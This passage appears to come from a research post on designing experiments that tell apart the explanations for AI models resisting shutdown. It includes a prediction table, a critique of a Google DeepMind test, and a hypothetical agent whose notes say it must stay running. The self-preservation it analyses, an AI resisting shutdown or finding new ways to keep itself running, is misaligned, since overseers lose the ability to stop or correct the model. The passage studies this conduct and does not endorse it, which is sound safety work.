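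A better experiment would change one thing at a time and give the model no instructions about whether to allow the shutdown, so that obedience couldn't hide a preference. One version could change the goal by having the user cancel the task. A second could change the model's belief by telling it that another system would finish the task equally well. A third would keep the facts the same but replace a dramatic story with a dull maintenance notice.

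| What changes | Resistance derived from the task | Final desire to keep running | Trained disposition to avoid shutdown | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user cancels the task | Stops | Continues | Continues if the situation resembles its training | Continues if it suits the character |
| Another system will finish the task equally well | Stops | Continues | Continues if the situation resembles its training | Continues if it suits the character |
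| A dull notice replaces the dramatic story | Continues | Continues | May weaken if the familiar cues are gone | Weakens or stops |

Google DeepMind's version with the newer model came close to the second test, but it told the model about the replacement and also instructed it to put shutdown first. The model already complied every time with those instructions alone, so mentioning the replacement couldn't make it more compliant. A more informative test would use the original wording, under which the model complied at once only 7% of the time, and add only that another model would finish the maths. If the model then stopped resisting, its resistance probably came from the goal of finishing the task.

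Such a result still wouldn't show whether the model had a separate desire to keep running. To look for one, researchers could use an agent that keeps notes during a long job. Early on, it might write "I must stay running" because nothing else can finish the work. The researchers could then delete the reason from its notes and, during an unrelated task, tell it that a second system had taken over the job. An agent that reconsidered what its goal required would stop protecting itself. One that relied on the note might keep protecting itself, and even find new ways to do so, until someone asked why it needed to stay running.
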